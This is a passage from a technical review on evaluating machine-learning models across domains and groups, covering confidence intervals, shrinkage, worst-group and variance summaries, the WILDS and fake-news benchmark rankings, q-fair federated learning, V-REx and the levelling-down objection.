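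**Confidence intervals.** An interval keeps the clinic in the results and shows how little data it has. The familiar Wald interval, the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. If a model mislabels the only photo from a camera, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 79%. For measured accuracy p and n examples, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

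with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares interval methods for small test sets, using a score that penalizes both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. Wilson intervals and the similar Jeffreys intervals scored best on simulated right-or-wrong data.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that bootstrapping is no better than the Wald interval for small groups, because many resamples lack some kind of case, such as positive predictions. The paper switches to Bayesian intervals when any count is below ten. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), Wald methods detected differences in small subgroups more often than theory predicted. Theory and simulation agreed more closely once subgroups had about 200 cases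 each.

An interval for the worst domain also has to allow for the domain having been chosen for its low score. Suppose 100 sites all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on 50 examples. The lowest-scoring site would be expected to get about 33 right. The ordinary Wilson interval for 33 out of 50 is 52% to 78%, which wrongly excludes 80%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of sites, which raises z to 3.48 and widens the interval to between 42% and 84%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) gives ordinary Wilson intervals for each subgroup of patients and applies the Bonferroni correction to its tests of whether the subgroup differs from everyone else.

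The corrected intervals also give an interval for the true minimum, from the lowest of the lower limits to the lowest of the upper limits, because the true minimum can't be higher than any site's true accuracy. For the 50 sites, both limits come from the clinic. The upper limit of 80.9% shows that at least one site's true accuracy is well below 90%. With seven correct predictions at the clinic instead of four, the upper limit would be 94%, and a real drop of 20 points could not be distinguished from chance.

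The lower limit is less useful when some domains are tiny. With 48 test cameras, one of which had a single photo, the lower limit for the worst camera's accuracy would be 8.5% or lower even if the model labeled every photo correctly.

The correction covers only the domains in the list. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) finds the worst group in each of 5,000 runs, then averages the results and gives an interval. It warns that the interval does not include uncertainty from how the researchers selected the groups.

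**Shrinkage.** This method moves each domain's measured accuracy towards the overall mean m, and moves small domains the most:

adjusted accuracy = m + (a_d − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ_d²)

Here τ² is the real variance between domains, which a developer can estimate with the corrected variance of Lum and colleagues. The result for the clinic assumes that real differences between sites have a standard deviation of 3 points. The clinic's standard error is 9.5 points, so the adjustment keeps only 9% of its 50-point difference from the mean. With 500 patients and the same accuracy of 40%, the adjustment would keep 83% of the difference, giving an adjusted accuracy of 48%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a regression for the related problem of estimating performance when several attributes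 define each subgroup.

Shrinkage usually brings the estimate for each domain closer to the truth, but the lowest adjusted accuracy tends to be higher than the worst domain's true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of 100 sites have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and each site has 50 examples. On average, the worst site's true accuracy is about 67%, the lowest measured accuracy is about 61%, and the lowest accuracy after shrinkage is about 72%. A developer who used the lowest adjusted accuracy as a safety limit would be too optimistic.

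**Averaging the worst few.** Averaging reduces the influence of a single unlucky domain. With 100 equally hard domains, the mean of the worst three varies roughly a third less from one test set to another than the minimum does. It still falls as the number of domains grows, as these expected values show for domains with a true accuracy of 80% and 50 examples:

| Summary | 10 domains | 100 domains |
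|---|---|---|
| Worst-domain accuracy | 71% | 66% |
| Mean of the worst three | 74% | 68% |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 71% | 70% |
| Tenth percentile (nearest rank) | 71% | 73% |

To compare benchmarks with different numbers of domains, it is better to average the worst-scoring fixed share of domains than a fixed number of them, provided that the domains are of similar size. Either average can hide how badly the worst domain does. If the worst three sites are a clinic at 40% and two hospitals at 90%, their mean is 73.3%, the same as for three sites at 73.3% each.

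## Does the choice of summary change which model looks most robust?

Koh and colleagues trained models with several methods on each WILDS dataset and scored many of them in more than one way. On the toxic comments, the model with the highest average accuracy has the lowest worst-group accuracy. On the satellite images and the poverty maps, ERM ranks first or ties for first on both measures. Scores also vary between training runs, so some apparent changes in ranking may be due to chance.

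### A clear reversal on the toxic comments

Besides ERM, reweighting and Group DRO, the comparison includes two methods designed to make a model work across domains. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's last-layer features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains.

All of these methods except ERM need the training comments divided into groups. Koh and colleagues tried dividing them by label (toxic or harmless), and by label together with whether the comment mentions Black people. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

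| Method | Training groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2% (0.1) | 56.0% (3.6) |
| Group DRO | Label | 90.2% (0.3) | 69.1% (1.8) |
| Group DRO | Label and Black identity | 89.9% (0.5) | 70.0% (2.0) |
| Reweighting | Label | 89.8% (0.4) | 69.2% (0.9) |
| Reweighting | Label and Black identity | 89.2% (0.6) | 66.2% (1.2) |
| IRM | Label and Black identity | 88.8% (0.7) | 66.3% (2.1) |
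| CORAL | Label and Black identity | 88.7% (0.5) | 65.6% (1.3) |

ERM beats reweighting by label by 2.4 points on average accuracy (standard error 0.2) but loses by 13.2 points on worst-group accuracy (standard error 1.7), and training noise can't explain either gap. The standard error of the gap between two methods' means over n runs each is √((s₁² + s₂²)/n), where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations across runs.

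These percentages are based on very different numbers of comments. Group DRO by label makes about 2,700 more errors than ERM on the 133,782 test comments. On the smallest group, toxic comments that mention the less common religions, its accuracy is 72.0%, compared with 57.4% for ERM, which is about 76 more correct answers out of 520. The extra errors are probably harmless comments flagged as toxic, because both retraining methods give toxic comments more weight.

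The three best models by worst-group accuracy are within 0.9 points of each other, so their order means little. Koh and colleagues added Black identity to the training groups because Group DRO by label correctly classified only 72.2% of harmless comments that mention Black people, the lowest figure for harmless comments about any identity. The resulting models did slightly better on comments that mention Black people but worse on some others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people, and these changes are barely visible in the average and the minimum.

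### Smaller changes in the other WILDS datasets

For the camera traps, the two measures are accuracy over all photos and macro F1, which gives every species equal weight. These are the results on new cameras over three training runs:

| Method | Average accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 73.3% (4.3) | 32.8 (0.1) |
| Group DRO | 72.7% (2.0) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| ERM | 71.6% (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |
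| Reweighting by species | 68.8% (1.6) | 26.2 (1.4) |
| IRM | 59.8% (3.7) | 15.1 (4.9) |

Group DRO's accuracy is 1.1 points higher than ERM's, which is within the standard error of 1.8, but its macro F1 is clearly lower, by 7.1 points with a standard error of 1.4. Empty photos and common species largely determine accuracy, so the drop in macro F1 must come mostly from rarer species. An ecologist who chose Group DRO for its accuracy would get a worse model for monitoring those species.

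Group DRO also has higher accuracy and lower macro F1 than reweighting by species on all four evaluation sets, two from the training cameras and two from new ones. This makes the change in order more believable, although the four results come from the same trained models. Reweighting by species uses the same weights as macro F1, but ERM still has the higher macro F1, so training with a metric's weights doesn't guarantee a better score on that metric.

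For the later satellite images, there are enough regional results to calculate the average over regions as well:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average over regions | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0% (0.6) | 51.6% | 32.3% (1.3) |
| Group DRO | 52.1% (0.5) | 50.7% | 30.8% (0.8) |
| IRM | 50.8% (0.1) | 49.1% | 30.0% (1.4) |
| CORAL | 50.5% (0.4) | 49.2% | 31.7% (1.2) |

ERM is first in every column. CORAL is last on average accuracy but second on accuracy in the worst region, which is Africa for all four models. Group DRO is 1.3 to 2.5 points more accurate than CORAL in each of the other regions and 0.9 points less accurate in Africa. The standard error of the gap in Africa is also 0.9 points, so the reversal may be due to chance. On test images from before 2013, the four models rank in the same order on average accuracy and worst-region accuracy.

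Koh and colleagues used years as the domains for group DRO, so it minimized the loss on the worst training year. It did not directly optimize for the worst region, Africa, and so would not necessarily do best there.

The order also holds for the poverty maps. The overall correlation between predicted and actual wealth is 0.78 for ERM and CORAL, 0.77 for IRM and 0.75 for Group DRO. The lower of the urban and rural correlations is 0.45 for ERM, 0.44 for CORAL, 0.43 for IRM and 0.39 for Group DRO. The standard deviations of these lower correlations, 0.06 to 0.07, reflect differences between the sets of test countries, not repeated training on the same data. They overstate the uncertainty in a comparison of methods because every method is tested on the same countries.

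For the Amazon reviews, the tenth-percentile accuracies are 53.8% for ERM, 53.3% for Group DRO, 52.9% for CORAL and 52.4% for IRM. With 75 reviews per reviewer, these averages match 39, 40 or 41 correct predictions for the tenth-percentile reviewer in each run. Group DRO's standard deviation of 0.0 fits 40 correct in all three runs. The best and worst methods differ by about one correct prediction out of 75, so the tenth percentile hardly separates them.

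The choice of domain can matter more than the choice of summary. On the tissue patches, with ten training runs per method, the order changes completely from one unseen hospital to the other:

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2% (1.4) | 59.5% (7.7) |
| IRM | 86.2% (1.4) | 64.2% (8.1) |
| Group DRO | 85.5% (2.2) | 68.4% (7.3) |
| ERM | 84.9% (3.1) | 70.3% (6.4) |

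ERM is 1.3 points behind CORAL at the validation hospital, which is close to the standard error of 1.1. At the test hospital, ERM is 10.8 points ahead, with a standard error of 3.2. A developer with labels only from the validation hospital would have had no reason to choose ERM.

### Fake-news detectors and unequal topics

In a more recent fake-news comparison, from *Where Detectors Fail*, DAMMFND and the paper's own system, EGMD, nearly tied on average accuracy, but EGMD's worst-topic accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The paper marks statistically significant improvements over the second-best system, but it marks none of the worst-topic results.

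Some topics also have very few posts. Weibo21, the dataset with the near tie, has 2,615 posts about society but only 339 about the military and 236 about science, before the split into training and test sets. The published accuracies suggest that the science test set had 28 posts, since EGMD's 96.43% equals 27 out of 28 and the 75.00% of another system, MMDFND, equals 21 out of 28.

DAMMFND's worst topic is military news, at 86.96%, which equals 20 correct out of 23 posts or 40 out of 46. If either is the actual count, one more correct answer would have made finance its worst topic, at 88.46%, and cut EGMD's lead in worst-topic accuracy from 2.7 points to 1.2. Even with 46 posts, the standard error of DAMMFND's military accuracy would be 5 points.

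The two systems may also have been tested on different posts, although the paper describes the data splits as identical. DAMMFND's accuracy on science is 94.12%, or 16 out of 17, which is impossible with 28 posts, even as an average over five runs. The near tie still shows how similar averages can accompany different minimums, but it is weak evidence that EGMD does better on its worst topic.

The paper's other Weibo dataset gives a stronger example of a reversal. Posts about society make up 49% of its 7,723 posts, and those about entertainment another 21%. The topic averages in this table weight the published accuracies for the nine topics equally:

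| System | Pooled accuracy | Topic average | Worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGMD | 93.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| FSRU | 92.7% | 87.4% | 74.4% |
| DAMMFND | 92.1% | 89.2% | 81.6% |
| MMDFND | 91.5% | 87.9% | 73.5% |
| MiMOE-FND | 90.5% | 90.9% | 87.7% |
| MFAN | 85.5% | 83.4% | 77.7% |
| COOLANT | 84.9% | 86.5% | 82.8% |
| MRML | 79.3% | 80.1% | 63.6% |

FSRU is second on pooled accuracy, fifth on the topic average and sixth on its worst topic. MiMOE-FND is fifth on pooled accuracy and second on both other measures. FSRU is more accurate than MiMOE-FND on society and entertainment and less accurate on the other seven topics. A website with the same mix of posts as the test data would make fewer errors with FSRU, while one that mainly needed to check health, politics and science would do better with MiMOE-FND.

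Seven topics support this reversal, so it doesn't depend on one tiny topic. The worst-topic column is much less reliable. International news, the worst topic for both FSRU and EGMD, has only 86 posts in the whole dataset. EGMD's 88.9% accuracy there is consistent with 8 correct answers out of 9. If so, one more error would lower its worst-topic accuracy to 77.8% and move it from first place to fourth.

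*Where Detectors Fail* also tests a balanced version of Weibo21, in which every topic has between 1,282 and 1,627 posts. On the original data, MMDFND's worst-topic accuracy was 75.0%, 12 points below DAMMFND's. On the balanced data it was 89.7%, against 85.0% for DAMMFND, although the two systems had almost the same pooled accuracy, at 91.6% and 91.3%. MMDFND's accuracy on science rose from 75.0% to 91.1%. More training posts may have improved the model, but more test posts also make the estimate less noisy, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Either way, which system had the higher worst-topic accuracy depended on the sizes of the topics.

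A worst-domain score can also hide differences that an average shows. On FineFake, an English dataset with six topics, five of the systems have worst-topic accuracies between 75.7% and 77.5%, while their pooled accuracies range from 79.9% to 85.8%. Ranking those five by their worst topic would rely on differences of less than two points and ignore the larger differences in pooled accuracy.

The paper's measure of error disparity ranks the systems differently. It adds up the absolute differences between each topic's false-positive and false-negative rates and the corresponding overall rates. On Weibo21, MRML has the second-lowest disparity of the eight systems, but also the second-lowest pooled accuracy, 71.7%, and the lowest worst-topic accuracy, 63.6%.

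### Average and worst-group accuracy often rise together

Across many models, average and worst-group accuracy often rise together. For *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They cite Miller and colleagues' accuracy-on-the-line results and Izmailov and colleagues (2022) for a linear relation between average performance and worst-group accuracy. Their own plots show a similar relation between worst-group accuracy and "adjusted accuracy".

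Adjusted accuracy is accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of examples from every group, so it corresponds to an average over groups, not to pooled accuracy. With four groups, the worst group's accuracy makes up a quarter of that average, which makes a positive correlation between adjusted and worst-group accuracy more likely. Raising the worst group's accuracy by 20 points and leaving the others unchanged would raise adjusted accuracy by five points.

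The same improvement may hardly affect pooled accuracy. In the celebrity photos, the smallest group has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%. If the test set had the same mix, a 20-point gain in that group would raise pooled accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and a small loss in the larger groups would outweigh that gain. The linear relationship Yang and colleagues found for adjusted accuracy therefore doesn't show that pooled accuracy and worst-group accuracy rise together.

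Average and worst-domain accuracy can still rise together, because a network with better features may classify every domain more accurately. The correlation between the two measures will be positive if the models being compared differ mostly in overall quality, but it can be negative if they differ mostly in which errors they make.

Among the six toxic-comment models that give rarer groups more weight in training, the correlation between average and worst-group accuracy is 0.92. Adding the seventh model, ERM, changes it to −0.66, because ERM has the highest average and by far the lowest worst-group accuracy. Seven models are too few to estimate a general correlation, but they show that its sign can depend on which methods a researcher includes. Even when the correlation is positive, one model can have a higher average than another but a lower worst-group accuracy.

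### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lowest of a model's precision scores (precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct). They call this a fundamental tradeoff and say it is alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

Their explanation is brief. When a group combines an attribute with a true label, accuracy in the group is a recall. Recall for sick patients doesn't count the healthy patients whom the model wrongly calls sick, but precision does. If π is the share of patients who are sick, r is the recall for sick patients, and f is the fraction of healthy patients whom the model flags, then

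precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

When few patients are sick, π is small and even a modest rise in f can lower precision a great deal.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are sick, and a model gives each patient a score. The hospital can flag only patients with high scores, or lower the threshold and flag more of them. The table compares the two thresholds with a better model:

| | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients not flagged | Worst group | Average of the two groups | Pooled accuracy | Precision |
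|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 60% | 98% | 60% | 79.0% | 94.2% | 76.9% |
| Low threshold | 85% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 48.6% |
| Better model | 85% | 98% | 85% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 82.5% |

Lowering the threshold finds 250 more sick patients and flags 720 more healthy ones. Worst-group accuracy and the average over groups rise, while pooled accuracy and precision fall. This is consistent with both correlations that Yang and colleagues report. Many of their 20 methods rebalance the classes or groups during training, which has a similar effect to lowering the threshold for a rare class.

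The better model flags no more healthy patients than the high threshold does, and it is ahead in every other column. The tradeoff therefore limits what one can gain by moving a threshold, but it doesn't apply to every pair of models. A negative correlation between the two measures across a collection of methods suggests that the methods mostly replace some errors with others instead of removing them, but a method with better features could raise both measures.

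Koh and colleagues give the size and accuracy of each group, so precision can also be calculated for one of the toxicity classifiers, group DRO by label. It catches 69.2% of the 1,260 toxic comments that mention Christians, or about 872, and wrongly flags 7.4% of the 12,101 non-toxic ones, or about 895. Its precision on these comments is therefore about 49%. The same calculation gives 57% for comments that mention Black people and values in between for the other six identities.

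About half of the comments it flags in each of these categories are harmless, even though it has one of the highest worst-group accuracies. Using precision also changes which identity looks worst served. Harmless comments that mention Black people are flagged 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for those that mention Christians. But a larger share of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, so flags on them are more often correct.

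### When the order is likely to change

If model A is more accurate than model B in every domain, A is also ahead on pooled accuracy, the domain average, the tenth percentile and worst-domain accuracy. Two of these measures can therefore rank the models in opposite orders only if each model is more accurate in at least one domain. Readers can easily check this when researchers publish the accuracy in every domain.

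Pooled accuracy and the domain average can disagree only if the domains differ in size, and the earlier formula for their difference also applies to the gap between two models:

pooled gap − domain-average gap = ρ · (s_n / n̄) · s_Δ

Here ρ is the correlation between a domain's size and Δ_d, and s_Δ is the standard deviation of Δ_d. For FSRU minus MiMOE-FND on the first Weibo dataset, the product is 0.754 × 1.32 × 5.71, or about 5.7 points. FSRU is 3.5 points behind on the topic average but 2.2 points ahead on pooled accuracy, because the larger topics more than make up the difference. If it had been six points behind on the topic average, with the same product, it would have been behind on pooled accuracy too.

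The gap between two models' worst-domain accuracies can't be larger than the largest difference between them in any single domain. If two models are within one point of each other in every domain, their worst-domain accuracies are also within one point. Models with similar average accuracy can have very different worst-domain accuracies, because large gains in some domains can cancel out large losses in others. A near tie on average accuracy is therefore a good reason to compare the models domain by domain, though differences in small domains may be noise.

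Methods that rebalance the training data are especially likely to change how models rank, but only for some kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues separately trained the part of a network that computes features and the final classifier, each with or without balanced data. Balancing the classifier's training data raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points where the main problem was unequal class sizes, and by 8.1 points where it was a misleading association between an attribute and the label. It made no difference where some attributes were rare, and lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points where some were missing from training.

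Averaging worst-group accuracy over datasets can hide this pattern. When neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, Group DRO used classes in place of groups. Its mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. More than half of that lead comes from CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, where Group DRO scored 74.7% and ERM 41.7%. ERM did better on five of the other 11 datasets.

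## Does a small spread across domains mean that a model is robust?

A small spread across domains doesn't by itself make a model robust, because a model can be equally bad everywhere. If two classes are equally common at every hospital, a model that guesses at random is right about 50% of the time at each one, so the variance of its accuracy across hospitals is close to zero. Researchers still use variance to describe models and to train them, especially in federated learning, where many people's devices jointly train one model.

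### What a change in variance can mean

Choosing the model with the smaller spread across domains can mean choosing the worse model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at each of ten sites, and retraining raises accuracy at three of them to 95% without changing the rest. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 6.9 points, although no site is worse off. Now suppose another model is right 60% of the time at one site and 90% of the time at nine others. Lowering accuracy at the nine to 80% cuts the standard deviation from 9 to 6 points without improving accuracy at any site.

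The spread also tends to be small when accuracy is very low. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) compares ways of training an image classifier across 100 simulated devices. One, agnostic federated learning (AFL), trains for the worst mixture of the devices' data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, AFL had the smallest standard deviation in all six settings, but its mean accuracy was only 5.6% to 14.6%, while the best method reached 18.3% to 36.5%. In one setting, AFL had a mean of 10.5% and a standard deviation of 5.2 points, compared with a mean of 28.2% and a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the paper's own method, FedPCD.

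Dividing the standard deviation by the mean does not solve this problem, because one could equally well use the mean accuracy or the mean error rate, and the two give opposite orders. Dividing by the mean accuracy gives 49% for AFL and 26% for FedPCD, while dividing by the mean error rate gives 6% for AFL and 10% for FedPCD. The mean accuracy on the worst tenth of devices is easier to interpret, and was 3.1% with AFL and 16.7% with FedPCD.

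### Subtracting the part due to chance

The measured variance also contains sampling error, which a developer can estimate and subtract with the correction of Lum and colleagues. Suppose five clinics have measured accuracies of 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%. Their variance is 62.5 squared percentage points, dividing by D − 1. With 40 patients per clinic, the squared standard error at the first clinic is 0.9 × 0.1/40 = 0.00225, or 22.5 squared points, and the average over the five clinics is 38.8. The correction depends heavily on the number of patients:

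| Patients per clinic | Measured variance | Expected from chance | Corrected variance | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 0 (−15.0 before rounding up to zero) | 0 points |
| 40 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 23.8 | 4.9 points |
| 400 | 62.5 | 3.9 | 58.6 | 7.7 points |

Twenty patients per clinic are too few to tell whether the clinics are equally good, so the zero in the first row doesn't show that they are.

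A bootstrap interval for the variance in accuracy across groups needs both corrections that Lum and colleagues proposed. They simulated 1,000 tests in which 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance was zero. None of the 95% bootstrap intervals included zero when they applied neither correction or only one. When they applied both, 99.7% of the intervals did. They warn that a developer who mistakes chance for a real disparity may retrain the model to remove the disparity, which would probably make the model less useful for every group.

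### q-fair federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to many devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back an update instead of the data, and the server averages the updates. Standard training minimizes the average loss across devices, usually weighted by how much data each device has. The resulting model may work poorly on devices with little or unusual data.

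Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across devices, which they measure mainly by variance. Their method, q-fair federated learning, raises each device's loss to a power:

minimize Σ_k p_k · F_k^(q+1) / (q + 1)

Here F_k is the average loss on device k and p_k is its usual weight. Differentiating this shows that training multiplies the device's usual weight by F_k^q. If one device has four times the loss of another, its weight relative to the other grows by a factor of 4 at q = 1 and 1,024 at q = 5. At q = 0, the method is standard training, and for very large q only the worst device matters.

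For equally weighted devices, Li and colleagues prove that the best solution at q = 1 has no more variance in training loss than the best solution at q = 0. The mean of the squared losses equals the variance plus the square of the mean loss. The solution at q = 1 has the lowest possible mean of squares, and the solution at q = 0 has the lowest possible mean loss, so the variance at q = 1 can't be higher. For the same reason, the mean loss at q = 1 can't be lower than at q = 0. The proof covers training loss, so they had to test whether accuracy on new data also becomes more uniform:

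| Data | Devices | q | Average accuracy | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 0 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 724 |
| Synthetic | 100 | 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100% | 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | 0 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 95.7% | 291 |
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | 5 | 87.7% | 69.9% | 94.0% | 48 |
| Tweets | 1,101 | 0 | 65.1% | 15.9% | 100% | 697 |
| Tweets | 1,101 | 1 | 66.5% | 23.0% | 100% | 509 |
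| Shakespeare | 31 | 0 | 51.1% | 39.7% | 72.9% | 82 |
| Shakespeare | 31 | 0.001 | 52.1% | 42.1% | 69.0% | 54 |

For each dataset, they chose the q that reduced variance the most while keeping average accuracy within 1% of its value at q = 0. Variance fell by 45% on average. Accuracy rose for the worst tenth on all four datasets and fell for the best tenth on two.

The vehicle result is the most convincing. Each sensor has about 190 test examples, so chance adds only about 6 squared points to the variance. The tweet results are much noisier because each account has only about five test tweets. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% on every account, chance alone would give the best tenth of accounts 100% and the worst tenth about 28%. A rough correction for this noise leaves a real variance of about 330 at q = 0 and 110 at q = 1. The true reduction may therefore be larger than the published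 27%, although this estimate assumes that every account has the same number of test tweets.

Li and colleagues also ran a control with 100 synthetic devices whose data all came from the same distribution. The model's true accuracy was therefore the same on every device, but the measured variance was 85 at q = 0 and 88 at q = 1. All of that variance came from chance, so training couldn't reduce it.

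Recent papers use the same summaries. *Learning to Collaborate Over Graphs* reports the mean, the standard deviation, and the worst tenth and fifth of devices. *CRAFT* (2026) reports the mean, the best tenth and the worst tenth. Irshaid and colleagues report the mean, the standard deviation and the worst tenth, and include q-fair training in their comparison.

The experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photos, used six settings that differ in how unevenly the classes are divided among devices and in how many devices train in each round. Compared with standard training, q-fair training had a lower standard deviation in all six settings, but a higher mean in only one and a higher worst tenth in three. The worst tenth rose most, from 18.7% to 24.0%, in the setting with the most uneven data and the fewest devices per round. In the three settings where the worst tenth did not rise,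 q-fair training had both a lower mean and a lower worst tenth. It would still count as fairer there under the variance definition, because its standard deviation was also lower, though by at most 0.24 points, which may be due to chance.

### Variance as a training penalty

The devices in these experiments belong to a fixed group. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, instead use variance to prepare a model for domains absent from training. Their method, V-REx, solves

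minimize Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

where R_e is the risk, or average loss, in training domain e, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0 there is no penalty, and the method minimizes the total risk as in ERM.

A new domain may differ from the training domains in the same way as they differ from each other, only more strongly. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, where each digit is colored red or green. Color predicts the right class 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Shape predicts it at most 75% of the time in each of the three domains.

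With error rate as the risk, a model that relies only on color has risks of 20% and 10% in the two training domains. The test domain lies on the same line, but seven steps beyond the first training domain, so its risk is

8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%

A model that uses only shape has a risk of 25% in both training domains, so the same calculation gives 8 × 25% − 7 × 25% = 25%. Because the two risks are equal, the result stays at 25% however far the difference between the domains is extended. Group DRO covers only mixtures of the training domains, which can't have negative weights such as −7. The argument doesn't apply to a new domain that differs in some other way, such as digits drawn with a thicker pen.

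In the experiment, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 22.3% for training on the worst mixture of domains. Krueger and colleagues note that they obtained some of the results in this comparison by tuning on the test set. They also ran V-REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a standard set of tests, choosing its settings with data from the training domains only:

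| Dataset | ERM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| VLCS (photos) | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| PACS (photos and drawings) | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 67.5% | 66.7% |

V-REx has almost no advantage here, even on colored digits. A variance penalty can help a lot when the training domains expose a misleading cue and the settings are right, but these results give little reason to expect it to help on ordinary image benchmarks.

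In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification, and propose a slightly different penalty that they show can find a stable predictor under certain conditions. *FAIRVAR* (2025) applies variance penalties to federated learning. The penalties generally improved accuracy, reduced variance or did both on CIFAR-100, but all the methods performed similarly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These tests measure the spread across 50 or 100 devices, so they provide little evidence about new domains.

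V-REx also has a problem when some domains are harder than others. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a domain that the model hasn't learned well from one with unpredictable labels, and that it can force the model to make equally bad predictions in every domain. It performed poorly in their simulations with unequal noise. The wheat sessions could cause the same problem, because the detector did much worse in Maricopa than at Saskatoon even after training on images from both. A strong enough penalty might close that gap by making the detector worse at Saskatoon.

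### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means equalizing results by making the better-served domains worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to it with the example of a lung cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose the system flags 70% of the Black patients who will develop cancer and 90% of the white patients who will. A hospital could raise the 70% to 80% by flagging more of the Black patients about whom the system is unsure, before false alarms became unacceptable. It could then close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, but this would leave more cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

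Methods that equalize groups while preserving accuracy tend to both raise the worse-served group and lower the better-served one. Changing a classifier's least confident predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, and every group has some of these predictions. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level would require changing more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy further.

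Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular fairness toolkits, and in both, performance rose for one sex and fell for the other, though two examples are too few to tell how common this is. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in recall between groups while lowering average recall for every group. Readers can't see such losses if a paper reports only the gap.

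They accept measures of inequality as a warning that a system may be harming some groups, but not as a way to decide which model to deploy. Instead, they propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum recall. A developer then has to improve the model's performance on the groups below the minimum and gains nothing by lowering it on the others.

The colored digits complicate the objection, because lower accuracy in the training domains can be worthwhile if it makes the model better elsewhere. V-REx lowered accuracy in the training domains from 87.4% to 71.5%, a large loss if people will use the model in those domains. But it also stopped the model from relying on color, and accuracy in the new domain rose by more than 50 points. Only a test on other domains can show whether accuracy there has improved.

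### Is it enough to read variance beside the mean?

Researchers who use variance usually reply that they don't use it alone. Li and colleagues limit how far the average may fall, and *FeDABoost* (2025), which defines the fairer model as the one with lower variance, also aims to reduce average loss. Reading the mean does expose the crudest cases. These are the results of Li and colleagues for five values of q on the synthetic data:

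| q | Average accuracy | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 724 |
| 0.1 | 81.1% | 22.1% | 100% | 666 |
| 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100% | 472 |
| 2 | 74.7% | 32.2% | 99.9% | 410 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 94.3% | 369 |

Going from q = 2 to q = 5 lowers the variance, but it also lowers the average by 7.5 points and doesn't improve the best or the worst tenth. A developer who looked at the average would probably reject q = 5. The choice between q = 0.1 and q = 1 is harder, because the mean and the variance don't show that the worst tenth gains nine points.

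Accuracy in the worst domain can fall even when the variance across domains shrinks and the mean stays the same. Suppose accuracy at four sites changes from 50%, 70%, 90% and 90% to 48%, 84%, 84% and 84%. The mean stays at 75% and the standard deviation falls from 16.6 to 15.6 points, but accuracy at the worst site drops by two points.

Irshaid and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, in the setting with the most uneven data and the fewest devices per round. Mean accuracy was 65.6% with FedLF, an earlier method, and 65.9% with one version of FedPCD. Both had a standard deviation of 13.0 points, but the worst tenth of devices averaged 38.6% with FedLF and 42.7% with FedPCD.

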